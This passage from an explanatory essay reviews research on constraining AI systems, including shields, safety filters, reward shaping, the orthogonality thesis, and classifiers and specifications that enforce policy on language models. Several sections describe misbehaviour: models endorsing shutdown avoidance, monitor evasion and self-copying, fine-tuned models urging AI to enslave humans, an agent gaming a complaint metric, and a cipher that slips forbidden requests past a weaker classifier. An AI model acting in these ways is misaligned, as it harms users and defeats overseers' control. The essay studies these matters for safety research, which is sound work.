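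One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent must never let it overflow or run dry, and it must keep the inlet valve in each position for at least three seconds. The inflow is at most 2 litres per second, and the outflow may be zero. The finished shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The program calculated the 93-litre limit, which isn't stated in the rule, from the rule and the model, so the shield gives the agent foresight it had not yet learned.

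Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

- Two grid worlds, in which a robot visits coloured areas in order while avoiding walls, bombs or a moving opponent. Shielded agents tended to learn faster.
- A simulated car driving around a block. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
- The water tank. Agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but shielded agents found it much sooner.
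- The video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation but did not change the agent's performance.

Extra feedback explains some of the faster learning. In the grid worlds, the agent could submit a ranked list of three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. When the shield rejected all three and chose another, the agent could update its estimates for four actions after a single step. In the larger grid world, only an agent that submitted a list and was not penalized for rejected actions found the best path. Shielded agents that submitted one action at a time learned a worse path.

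### How much a shield can do for a poor policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tests shields on six tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one task, the agent must cross a maze of traps. Without a shield, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, a random agent could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. The agent could reach the exit without the shield but usually failed to, whereas with the shield it usually succeeded if it had enough time.

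However, Carr and colleagues' shield enforces a reach-avoid specification, which requires the agent to avoid bad states and eventually reach good ones. The shield keeps the agent out of traps and also out of dead ends, from which it could no longer reach the goal. A shield that enforced only "don't crash" would let the agent move to a safe corner and stay there. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about the goal.

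Something like this happened to unshielded agents in a task with patrolling robots. They learned to hide in a corner and scored about −100, when the best possible score was +991. The unshielded agents had more options, including the best one, but did not find it, which shows why the inequality is a poor guide to learning.

Shielded agents generally learned faster and often ended up with better policies. The benefit was small in Evade, where the agent must reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. The shield rarely ruled out a useful action, and unsafe actions seldom led to a collision. The shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the door from about 1% to 8%, but it barely improved the trained agent.

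Building a shield takes work, because someone has to model the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that connects shields to standard training programs. The user chooses how much risk to accept. If the threshold is 5% over 15 steps, for example, the shield allows an action only if the agent can then keep the probability of an accident within those steps to 5% or less. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least dangerous ones. TempestPy generates the model automatically for a set of small grid worlds, but the user still has to write one for other environments.

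### What the agent learns behind a shield

A shield can make an agent look more careful than it is. If a shield silently replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, and the agent receives the reward for the safe one, the agent has no reason to avoid the dangerous action. Alshiekh and colleagues recognised this problem and concluded that the shield has to stay on after training.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a two-player version of Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training in every case, but in most experiments they learned less safe policies than agents trained without a shield. An agent behind a silent shield never receives the penalty for crashing, so it can't learn from it. "Informed" shields, which penalized the agent for each action they blocked, did not solve the problem in most experiments.

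Carr and colleagues had more success removing the shield gradually. They trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes (complete attempts at the task), then either switched it off at once or applied it less and less often. The agents kept learning in both cases. The table shows the number of violations for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks.

| Training condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
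|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

When the shield is removed gradually, the agent gets used to acting for itself while the shield still catches many of its mistakes. It occasionally suffers the consequences of an unsafe action and can learn from them. The results show that a shield can leave a lasting improvement in the agent if training continues as the shield is phased out. They don't contradict the results from Snake, where Könighofer and colleagues examined policies that agents had learned behind a shield.

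Whether shielding improves the agent's abilities therefore depends on whether the shield counts as part of it. The policy and shield together are safe from the first step and learn faster in many tasks, but the policy alone may be worse than one that learned without a shield.

### The separation theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering an agent's actions during training need not make its final performance worse, although many researchers have assumed that it will.

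Safety filters start with a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. In some other states, nothing the agent does can rule out failure, as when a car is moving too fast to stop before a cliff. Excluding both kinds of state leaves the largest set within which the agent can stay safe forever. A perfect filter replaces every action that could take the agent outside this set and leaves all other actions unchanged.

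The agent trains with the filter in place, as if it were part of the environment. If the agent's policy comes within ε of the best possible performance in this filtered environment, then, for every starting state s in the safe set,

V_filtered(s) ≥ V*_safe(s) − ε

Here V_filtered is the total reward the policy can expect when it runs behind the same filter, with later rewards counting for less. V*_safe is the highest such total any policy can achieve without ever risking failure. As training improves and ε shrinks to zero, the filtered agent becomes as good as the best safe agent.

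A perfect filter turns every unsafe action into a safe one and lets every safe action through, so the filtered agent can do exactly what a safe agent could. The best result it can achieve is therefore the same as a safe agent's, even if it doesn't know that the filter exists.

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best *safe* policy, which may be much worse than the best policy overall. For example, suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for cutting across a motorway, where a truck might hit it, and 7 for using a bridge. The theorem guarantees that a well-trained robot behind a perfect filter will earn 7. The constraint itself causes the loss of 3, so no filter can recover it, but the theorem rules out any additional loss from enforcing the constraint with a filter.

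It also requires several conditions:

- A perfect filter exists.
- Every training episode starts in the safe set.
- The environment's behaviour and the rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm eventually finds a nearly optimal policy. The theorem doesn't say how long this takes.

The perfect filter is the hardest condition to meet. Oh and colleagues say that computing their type of filter exactly becomes impractical beyond six continuous state dimensions, and their test environment has more than 40 observation dimensions. They therefore trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version used the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and then tried to stop.

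In the experiments, a simulated car either drove to a goal between pillars or circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. The filter that simulated the car's future had no violations in five training runs on each task. The filter that relied on the network's estimate made some mistakes, but it led to fewer violations than two standard methods without filters. Final performance with either filter was at least as good as with the standard methods.

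On the circling task, the car with the simulating filter learned faster than an unfiltered car and ended with a higher score. This is compatible with the inequality, because the unfiltered car could have driven the same route but did not learn to. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the car from spending time on routes that ended at the wall. But the filter had itself been trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, so the filtered car benefited from training that the unfiltered car did not have.

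In the 2025 position paper *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier argued that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment. The separation theorem is a strong argument for that view where its conditions hold, but it is much harder to apply to a language model because nobody can define the boundary of the safe set. Physics determines the last moment at which braking helps a car approaching a cliff, but there is no comparable way to calculate the point in a long conversation after which harm becomes unavoidable.

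### Constraints that others can see

A constraint can also help an agent that already makes the best possible choices, if other agents know about the constraint. Game theorists often show this with a trust game. Ann decides whether to trust Bob. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, Bob can either honour her trust, which gives each of them 2, or betray it, which gives Ann −1 and Bob 3.

Suppose both care only about their own payoff. Bob would betray Ann to get 3 instead of 2. Ann expects this and doesn't trust him, so both get 0. Now suppose a constraint makes betrayal impossible and Ann knows it. Trusting Bob gives her 2, so she trusts him, and Bob gets 2 instead of 0 because he has lost the option to betray her.

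The inequality still holds for any fixed choice by Ann. If she trusts Bob regardless, the constraint lowers his payoff by 1, and if she never trusts him, it makes no difference. He gains because the constraint changes what she does. The outcome in which both get 2 already existed in the game, but they could not reach it without the constraint.

Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that people can strengthen their position by limiting their own freedom. This works only if the other side believes in the limit. If Ann thinks Bob is bound with probability q, she expects a payoff of 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 from trusting him, so she should trust him only if q is more than 1/3. Bob gets 3 if he only pretends to be bound and she believes him, so she has reason to ask for proof.

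The same logic could apply to AI. A hospital might refuse to give an AI agent access to patient records unless it could verify that the agent cannot send them elsewhere. The constraint would then add to the agent's resources, although through the hospital's decision to grant access.

A visible constraint can harm others, or even the agent that has it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver swerves, but at the other's expense. If pedestrians know that a driverless car will always brake for them, they can step into the road whenever they like, and the car may take much longer to get anywhere.

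## Objectives: final goals and hints about how to reach them

If a system could pursue any objective equally well, choosing one for it would steer it without making it more capable. The orthogonality thesis makes this plausible.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, even one as strange as counting grains of sand. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. There are exceptions, such as the goal of becoming stupid, because a highly intelligent agent that achieved it would no longer be highly intelligent.

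A formula from decision theory gives the simplest reason to believe the thesis. A planning agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, P is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is, and U is how much the outcome counts towards its goal. The agent's knowledge is in P and its skill is in searching through actions. If someone replaces U with −U, the agent uses the same knowledge and skill to bring about what it used to avoid.

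In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the thesis in three steps. He first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are possible, both in theory and physically. His theoretical example is AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and would need unlimited computation. He then argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can give it a very wide range of goals. Finally, he extends this claim to any superintelligent agent that humans could build directly or indirectly.

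### Objections to the thesis

Some critics think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and act on it. Armstrong's draft paper *General purpose intelligence* challenges this view and tries to make its supporters argue for it instead of assuming it. The usual reply is that an agent can know a moral truth without being motivated by it. For example, a planner could predict perfectly which of its actions people would condemn and use the prediction only to avoid getting caught. This reply fails if moral knowledge necessarily motivates whoever has it, and philosophers still dispute whether it does.

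Another objection is that the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the argument for AI risk. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that the thesis depends on reading intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. Human intelligence also includes the ability to question one's ends. Critics argue that a machine with only the first ability might not be general enough to threaten humanity, while a machine with both might reject a foolish goal. But an agent that questions its goal has to judge any new one by some standard, and if it judges by its present goal, it will usually keep that goal. The first half of the objection is also doubtful, since skill at finding means might be enough to make a machine dangerous.

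Apart from these two objections, the thesis has a more practical limit, which is that it only concerns which agents are possible. It can be true even if ordinary training produces only a narrow range of them. It also does not imply that someone could take out a trained system's goal and replace it, because a neural network may have no separate component that matches the formula's symbol for the goal. The essay *Steering systems* defines a steering system by its ability to choose actions that lead to specified outcomes, and leaves open whether the specification is a separable part of the system.

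### What a chess engine knows besides the goal

Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any human. Its final goal comes from the rules of chess, under which checkmate wins. *Steering systems* notes that Stockfish aims to win at both level 1 and level 9, but plays much better at level 9. The goal therefore can't explain the difference in strength.

In principle, the rules of chess alone are enough for perfect play, because the game is finite and a program with unlimited time could follow every line to its end. But a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead three moves for each side means searching 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences, unless the program can rule some out early. For a whole game with 40 moves for each side, the number is around 10¹²³. An engine therefore has to stop partway and estimate which side stands better. This estimate is a hint about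 how to reach the goal.

Better hints make the engine stronger. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions that a hand-written formula had judged before. In 60,000 fast games against the old version, played under the same rules and time limits, the new one scored about 63%, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo rating scale for chess. The developers had trained the network on millions of positions that the older evaluation had scored with the help of search, so the new hint contained the results of earlier computation.

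*Steering systems* describes a similar tradeoff between hints and computation in a hypothetical AI that searches through possible futures. If the AI has unlimited time and perfect predictions, the part that selects promising actions can be very simple, because the AI can check everything. The less time the AI has, the more this part must narrow the search.

Hints also make a goal harder to replace. Suppose someone changes one line of an engine's code so that it tries to get itself checkmated. The evaluation still favours positions that are good for winning, so the engine will play the new game badly. Reversing the evaluation would not be enough, because an opponent who refuses to give checkmate has to be forced into it, and a queen is useful for that. The engine needs a new evaluation, which takes work. A planner with unlimited search could switch goals without losing any skill, but a real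 one loses the part of its skill that consists of hints for the old goal.

### Reward shaping

Reinforcement learning makes the difference between a goal and a hint precise. Rewards may come only at the end of a long task, so designers often add smaller ones along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The agent may then pursue the extra rewards instead of the task.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle on a line of four positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal from the last position gives 100. To help the rider, the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the rider gains 1 by going forward and back again. Repeating this forever is worth more than reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem in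 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

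whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The number γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the bicycle example, moving back now costs an extra 3, which cancels the bonus for moving forward.

Their theorem states that a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The proof is short. Over a journey from s₀ to s_T, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the extra rewards add up to

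γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero in the final state, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀). Every policy's total reward changes by this amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other added reward can make a worse policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A potential-based reward is therefore purely a hint. It can change how quickly an agent learns to succeed without changing what counts as success.

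Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why. Many agents keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward they expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they correct the estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward received. Wiewiora compares an agent that receives the shaping reward with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for s. The first agent's error contains an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because of the reward. The second agent's error contains exactly the same extra amount because of its estimates. Given the same experiences, the two agents make the same corrections throughout learning. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if, as is usual, their choices depend only on the differences between estimates for the same state.

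For these agents, the extra reward looks like part of the objective but works as advance knowledge of which states are promising.

### A corridor of ten steps

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of squares numbered from 0 to 10. It starts on square 0, where it can only move forward because there is a wall behind it. On all the other squares it can move forward or back. Each step gives a reward of -1, and the exit is on square 10.

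An agent with no sense of direction moves at random. Lovász (1993), in *Random Walks on Graphs*, shows that it then takes 2k − 1 steps on average to get from square k − 1 to square k. Getting to square 10 takes

1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100

steps on average. Now the designer adds a potential equal to minus the number of steps left, Φ(s) = −(10 − s), with γ = 1.

| Move | Reward without the hint | Extra reward | Reward with the hint |
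|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −2 |

An agent that knows what each move will earn, but looks only at its next reward, now walks straight to the exit in 10 steps. Without the hint, both moves would look equally good to it.

The hint makes the agent more reliable. It doesn't let the agent reach anything new, since a random walker also gets out eventually, and it doesn't make the agent move faster. To get out within 10 steps, a random walker has to guess right on nine squares in a row, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening, while an agent with the hint always succeeds. The difference corresponds to nine bits of information, or to one bit if the agent already knows that the right direction is the same on every square.

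The benefit of a hint increases with the length of the task. In a corridor of 100 steps, an agent moving at random takes 10,000 steps on average, while one that knows the direction takes 100. The benefit grows faster when mistakes undo earlier progress. If ten doors in a row each have two buttons, one that opens the door and one that sends the agent back to the start, pressing buttons at random takes 2,046 presses on average. An agent that knows the right buttons needs 10.

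A hint can also be wrong. With Φ(s) = −s, an agent that looks only one step ahead moves back and forth between squares 0 and 1 forever. Walking to the exit is still the best policy, as the theorem guarantees, and an agent that keeps exploring can learn this, but the bad hint slows it down.

### Where a good hint comes from

The potential in the corridor is perfect because it equals the optimal value of each square, the best total reward obtainable from there. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *EvIL* that if actions have predictable results, an agent with a perfect potential needs to plan only one step ahead. A perfect potential can also make learning exponentially faster. But except in small problems, the optimal values are difficult to compute without the optimal policy. Someone who can write down a perfect potential has already solved the task, and the agent only has to follow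 the solution.

Imperfect potentials also contain knowledge. Klassen describes one for an agent crossing a grid. Each of the agent's moves goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the number of moves needed, and the potential is the negative of that estimate. To write it, the designer had to know where the goal was and how reliable the moves were.

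In some experiments, people supply the knowledge. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked participants to name intermediate states on the way to a goal, and raised the potential each time an agent reached the next one. Ten people did this for two navigation tasks, and the study also included a robotic picking task. Agents with this help learned more efficiently than agents without it. They also outperformed agents given random intermediate states, so the benefit came from what the participants knew and not just from extra rewards.

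A computer can produce hints too. Sapora's team improved a potential by randomly varying it over many rounds and keeping the versions that made new agents learn fastest. No human had to supply the solution, but the search took a great deal of computation.

Even a perfect potential may not help an agent learn quickly if the agent's initial value estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the optimal values as a potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose initial estimates were all zero learned quickly, but those whose estimates were all 1 or all −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. The right action earned a shaped reward of zero, and every wrong action earned less. Agents that started at 1 overestimated every action, so they kept trying alternatives.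 Agents that started at −1 could get stuck on a poor action because it turned out better than they had estimated.

Preventing a hint from changing the goal can also make the hint less useful. The video game Montezuma's Revenge rewards players so rarely that researchers often give agents a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods that stop such a bonus from altering the optimal policy. One subtracts all the accumulated bonuses at the end of each attempt. None of the earlier methods outperformed the plain bonus, even though the plain bonus can distract agents from the game. A new method that changes the bonus only where it would alter which action is best outperformed the plain bonus.

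Many real objectives mix goals with hints. A rule that a delivery robot must not hit anyone is a goal, because it defines failure. A penalty for driving within a metre of a pedestrian could be either. If its only purpose is to prevent collisions, it is a hint, and a robot that could predict collisions perfectly would not need it. Even that robot would need the penalty if people dislike close passes, because avoiding them would then be part of the goal.

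### Steering more capable models

Language models have no line of code that states their goal, so researchers have to test how easily guidance changes their behaviour. Guiding models may become harder as they improve, because a stronger optimizer could find more loopholes in its objective, and training might produce a system that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only while being tested.

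*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* treats this as an open question. Its experiment used 76 scenarios that tempt a model to avoid shutdown, evade monitoring, copy itself or use other strategies that would serve almost any goal. One version of each prompt ended with a short text encouraging these strategies, and another with a text forbidding them. The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (trained weights) in three variants: base models with no further training, "Instruct" models trained to follow instructions, and "Thinking" models trained to reason at length. The table gives the share of replies that a second model judged to propose or endorse the strategies.

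| Model | Encouraged | Forbidden | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

Model size had no consistent effect on how strongly the models responded to the added text. The larger Instruct model responded more than the smaller one, while the larger Base and Thinking models responded less. When the text forbade the strategies, the two Instruct models differed by only about one reply, and differences of a few percentage points shouldn't be given much weight, according to the paper. Some of the improvement came from refusals, as the 30B Instruct model declined about 20% of requests when the strategies were forbidden.

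Training made a much larger difference than size. Instruct models responded to written objectives far more strongly than base models did, so the ability to follow them comes partly from being trained to treat such sentences as objectives.

The results count against the claim that greater capability must make models harder to steer. But they come from one family of fairly small models and from written answers to imagined situations. They also show that a malicious user can steer a model toward bad behavior by adding a sentence, as easily as a developer can steer it toward good behavior.

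### Narrow training and broad conduct

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly elsewhere, which suggests that its goals are not separate parts. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

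In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same kind of code did not have this broad effect. This suggests that the code's apparent purpose mattered. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly supply bad code, and not just a habit of writing it.

Such training can also damage a model's abilities, but it doesn't have to. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report that an open model trained on the insecure code gave coherent answers only 67% of the time. With new training data, such as bad medical advice, they produced broadly misaligned models whose answers were coherent 99% of the time. Coherence is a much cruder measure than a benchmark of knowledge or reasoning, so it could have missed a smaller loss of ability.

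These experiments support part of the orthogonality thesis, because a model can become malicious and stay articulate. They fit less well with the idea that a goal can be replaced on its own, because changing one kind of conduct changed many others. Developers therefore can't assume that a narrow objective will have only narrow effects.

### Forbidden routes and their neighbours

A system that can search for good plans can also usually find another when someone forbids one of them. *Steering systems* asks whether Stockfish could still win if someone banned certain openings or moves. An engine that knows about the ban searches the remaining moves for the best one, so the ban weakens its play only slightly unless it removes every good move.

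The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent's best plan is to delete them. If the company forbids deletion, the agent plans to mark every complaint as resolved. If the company forbids that too, the agent makes the complaint form impossible to find. Each plan scores well by lowering the number of complaints without helping customers.

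A stronger optimizer loses less from each ban. Suppose an optimizer considers n plans whose scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. The best plan scores n/(n + 1) on average, and if someone forbids the best k plans, the best remaining one scores (n − k)/(n + 1). With five plans forbidden, the average score of an optimizer that considers 10 plans drops from 0.91 to 0.45, while that of one that considers 1,000 drops only from 0.999 to 0.994.

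The argument assumes that the objective stays the same and that designers forbid plans one at a time. A shield is harder to get around, because it blocks every action that could lead to a forbidden state. Likewise, the company could forbid any outcome in which an unresolved complaint no longer shows up as open, instead of listing the ways to produce it. But then the agent, or whatever checks its plans, must be able to tell whether a complaint has really been resolved.

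## What must be known to apply a specification

In the complaints example, the ability to tell whether a complaint has really been resolved has to come from something other than the rule, such as an employee who checks the agent's work, a second AI system or the agent itself. Cybernetics has some exact results about what a regulator needs to meet a target. The evidence about rules written in English is less exact and comes mostly from tests of language models.

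### Requisite variety

Ashby stated his law of requisite variety in a 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Variety here means the number of different states something can be in. A disturbance occurs, a regulator responds, and the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome. The law applies if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes as long as the response stays the same. In that case,

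number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose a turntable should point north, but someone knocks it into one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. A motor can either leave it alone or turn it by 180 degrees. With only two responses, the motor must respond the same way to at least four of the eight disturbances. The same response keeps different directions different, so the table can still end up in at least four directions. The motor can limit it to exactly four by turning the table whenever it points south, south-west, west or north-west, so that it always ends up pointing north, north-east, east or south-east. The disturbances have a variety of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and two responses can remove only one bit.

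A motor that can make all eight turns can always return the table to north, but only if a sensor reports which way the table is pointing. If the sensor reports only which half of the circle the table is in, the motor can use at most two of its turns, one for each reading, and the table could still end up in any of at least four directions. The instruction "point north" is the same in every version of the example. It sets the target but gives the motor no extra turns and no information about the table's position.

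A spring that returns the table to north from any position would need no sensor. It gets around the law because every disturbance leads to the same outcome, as with the "reset" action in Touchette and Lloyd's work on control. Some safety rules can be enforced by a similar mechanism, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Nobody has found such a mechanism for "do not help anyone commit fraud", because the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and part of a fraud in another.

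### When a regulator needs a model

Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) made a stronger claim, known as the good regulator theorem. Their regulator selects a response based on the state of a system to make the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, to minimize its entropy.

The proof first shows that an optimal regulator produces only one outcome for each state. If a regulator sometimes gave different responses to the same state, and these led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always giving the response whose outcome is already more common. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one, which makes it simpler without making it perform worse. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always gives the same response to the same state.

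Conant and Ashby call this fixed relation between states and responses a model, but most people mean more by the word. The turntable's spring does the same thing in every state, which satisfies the theorem even though the spring stores no information about the table. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

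Wentworth also repaired the theorem. In his version, the regulator observes the system, stores what it has learned in memory, and only then is given one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows the best performance has to contain a model of the system in the ordinary sense, namely the probability of every possible state given the observations.

The turntable shows why the variety of tasks matters. If the motor can only turn the table by 180 degrees and always has to bring it into the same half of the circle, one bit of memory is enough. If it might later have to bring the table into any half of the circle, it must store the exact direction, which takes three bits. Similarly, a reflex may be enough to enforce one narrow rule, but a rule like "avoid harm" covers situations nobody listed in advance, so it calls for something closer to a model of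 the world.

Another repair makes the model depend on the observer. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment. Their result covers more cases than the 1970 theorem, but it doesn't imply that the agent contains a separate component that stores those beliefs.

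Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. For a simple example, suppose a hill would slow a car by 10 kilometres per hour, and its cruise control adds power in proportion to the shortfall in speed. The extra power falls to zero when the shortfall does, so this controller can never fully make up for the hill. If each 1 km/h of shortfall adds enough power to offset 4 km/h of slowing, the car settles at 10/(1 + 4) = 2 km/h below the set speed.

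A controller that adds up the shortfall over time can do better, because the total and the extra power both stay constant after the shortfall disappears. Since it can produce a constant output without any input, it is a model of a constant disturbance. Similarly, a stabiliser that completely cancels the effect of regular waves on a ship needs a component that oscillates at the waves' frequency.

Francis and Wonham's result applies to controllers that remove the error completely and keep doing so when the controlled system's properties change slightly. A controller that can tolerate a small error needs no internal model. The required model is also very limited. For example, cruise control has to model a hill as a steady push on the car, but it doesn't have to model how steep a particular hill is.

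### Written rules and their readers

People have long written rules that depend on their readers' understanding. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI's reward function to an employment contract. Nobody can write a contract that states what to do in every possible situation. Real contracts work because courts, customs and common sense fill in what they leave out. For example, a removal firm doesn't have to tell its workers not to break a glass door on the way to the van. The paper proposes research into AI that can use this outside structure to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do.

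Principles can also conflict. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example "Be helpful and harmless", which names two aims without settling which takes priority in a given case. Spizzirri argues that no correct weighting of such values exists, a disputed position in philosophy. Even if one does exist, the specification doesn't state it, so the reader still has to decide which aim takes priority.

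Developers of language models now write long specifications. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024. A person or a system still has to turn the text into behaviour.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model do most of the work of applying a short list of principles. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer in light of one principle, and rewrote it. The developers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices provided the scores for reinforcement learning. People supplied the principles and ratings of helpfulness, but did not label which answers were harmful. Larger models were better at picking the less harmful of two answers, so the same principles were more useful with a more capable model.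 Almost all the extra computation takes place during training, when the model writes several texts for each example.

Deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about the text of a specification before it answers:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant part of the safety specification, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
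2. A second model, which also has the specification, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers remove the specification from the requests and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, again with a judge model that can read the specification.

Most of the understanding needed to apply a specification comes from the model's existing ability to read and reason, with help from the judge during training. Recalling the rules saves computation, because including a 20,000-word specification would add roughly 27,000 tokens to each conversation. But the model has to write out its reasoning every time. If it writes 600 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, the reasoning triples the amount of text it produces. Guan and colleagues found that more reasoning led to better results on a difficult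 test of resistance to jailbreaks.

### Classifiers that apply a policy

Developers can also leave the main model as it is and have a second model check what goes in and comes out. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%, and the share of ordinary requests it refused rose by 0.38 percentage points.

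Anthropic reduced the extra computation to about 1% in a version it described in January 2026. A check that uses very little computation examines the main model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a more powerful classifier. The check is hard to classify as either the main model applying its own rules or a separate model applying them, because it uses what the main model has already computed about the conversation.

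Some classifiers take the policy as input each time they run. OpenAI released two of these in October 2025, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A company can change its policy by editing the text, without training a new classifier, but a reasoning model has to process each item. OpenAI wrote that safety reasoning had taken up as much as 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still be more accurate.

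Whether these arrangements add capability depends on which model applies the rules. When the guided model applies them itself, it uses understanding it already had, and the specification directs that understanding to a new purpose. A separate classifier adds its own trained weights, so the whole system can recognise things that the guided model would have missed. Most of that ability comes from the classifier rather than the specification, and giving the same specification to a weaker classifier would show how much. A classifier that understands less than the guided model also leaves gaps. For example, a user can make a forbidden request in a cipher that the guided model can read but the classifier can't.

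Safety scores often don't distinguish between these arrangements. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores of 1.00, but only because separate filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Models scored on their own behaviour ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 1.00 for Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't show how safe the model is without the filter.

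### Safety scores and general ability

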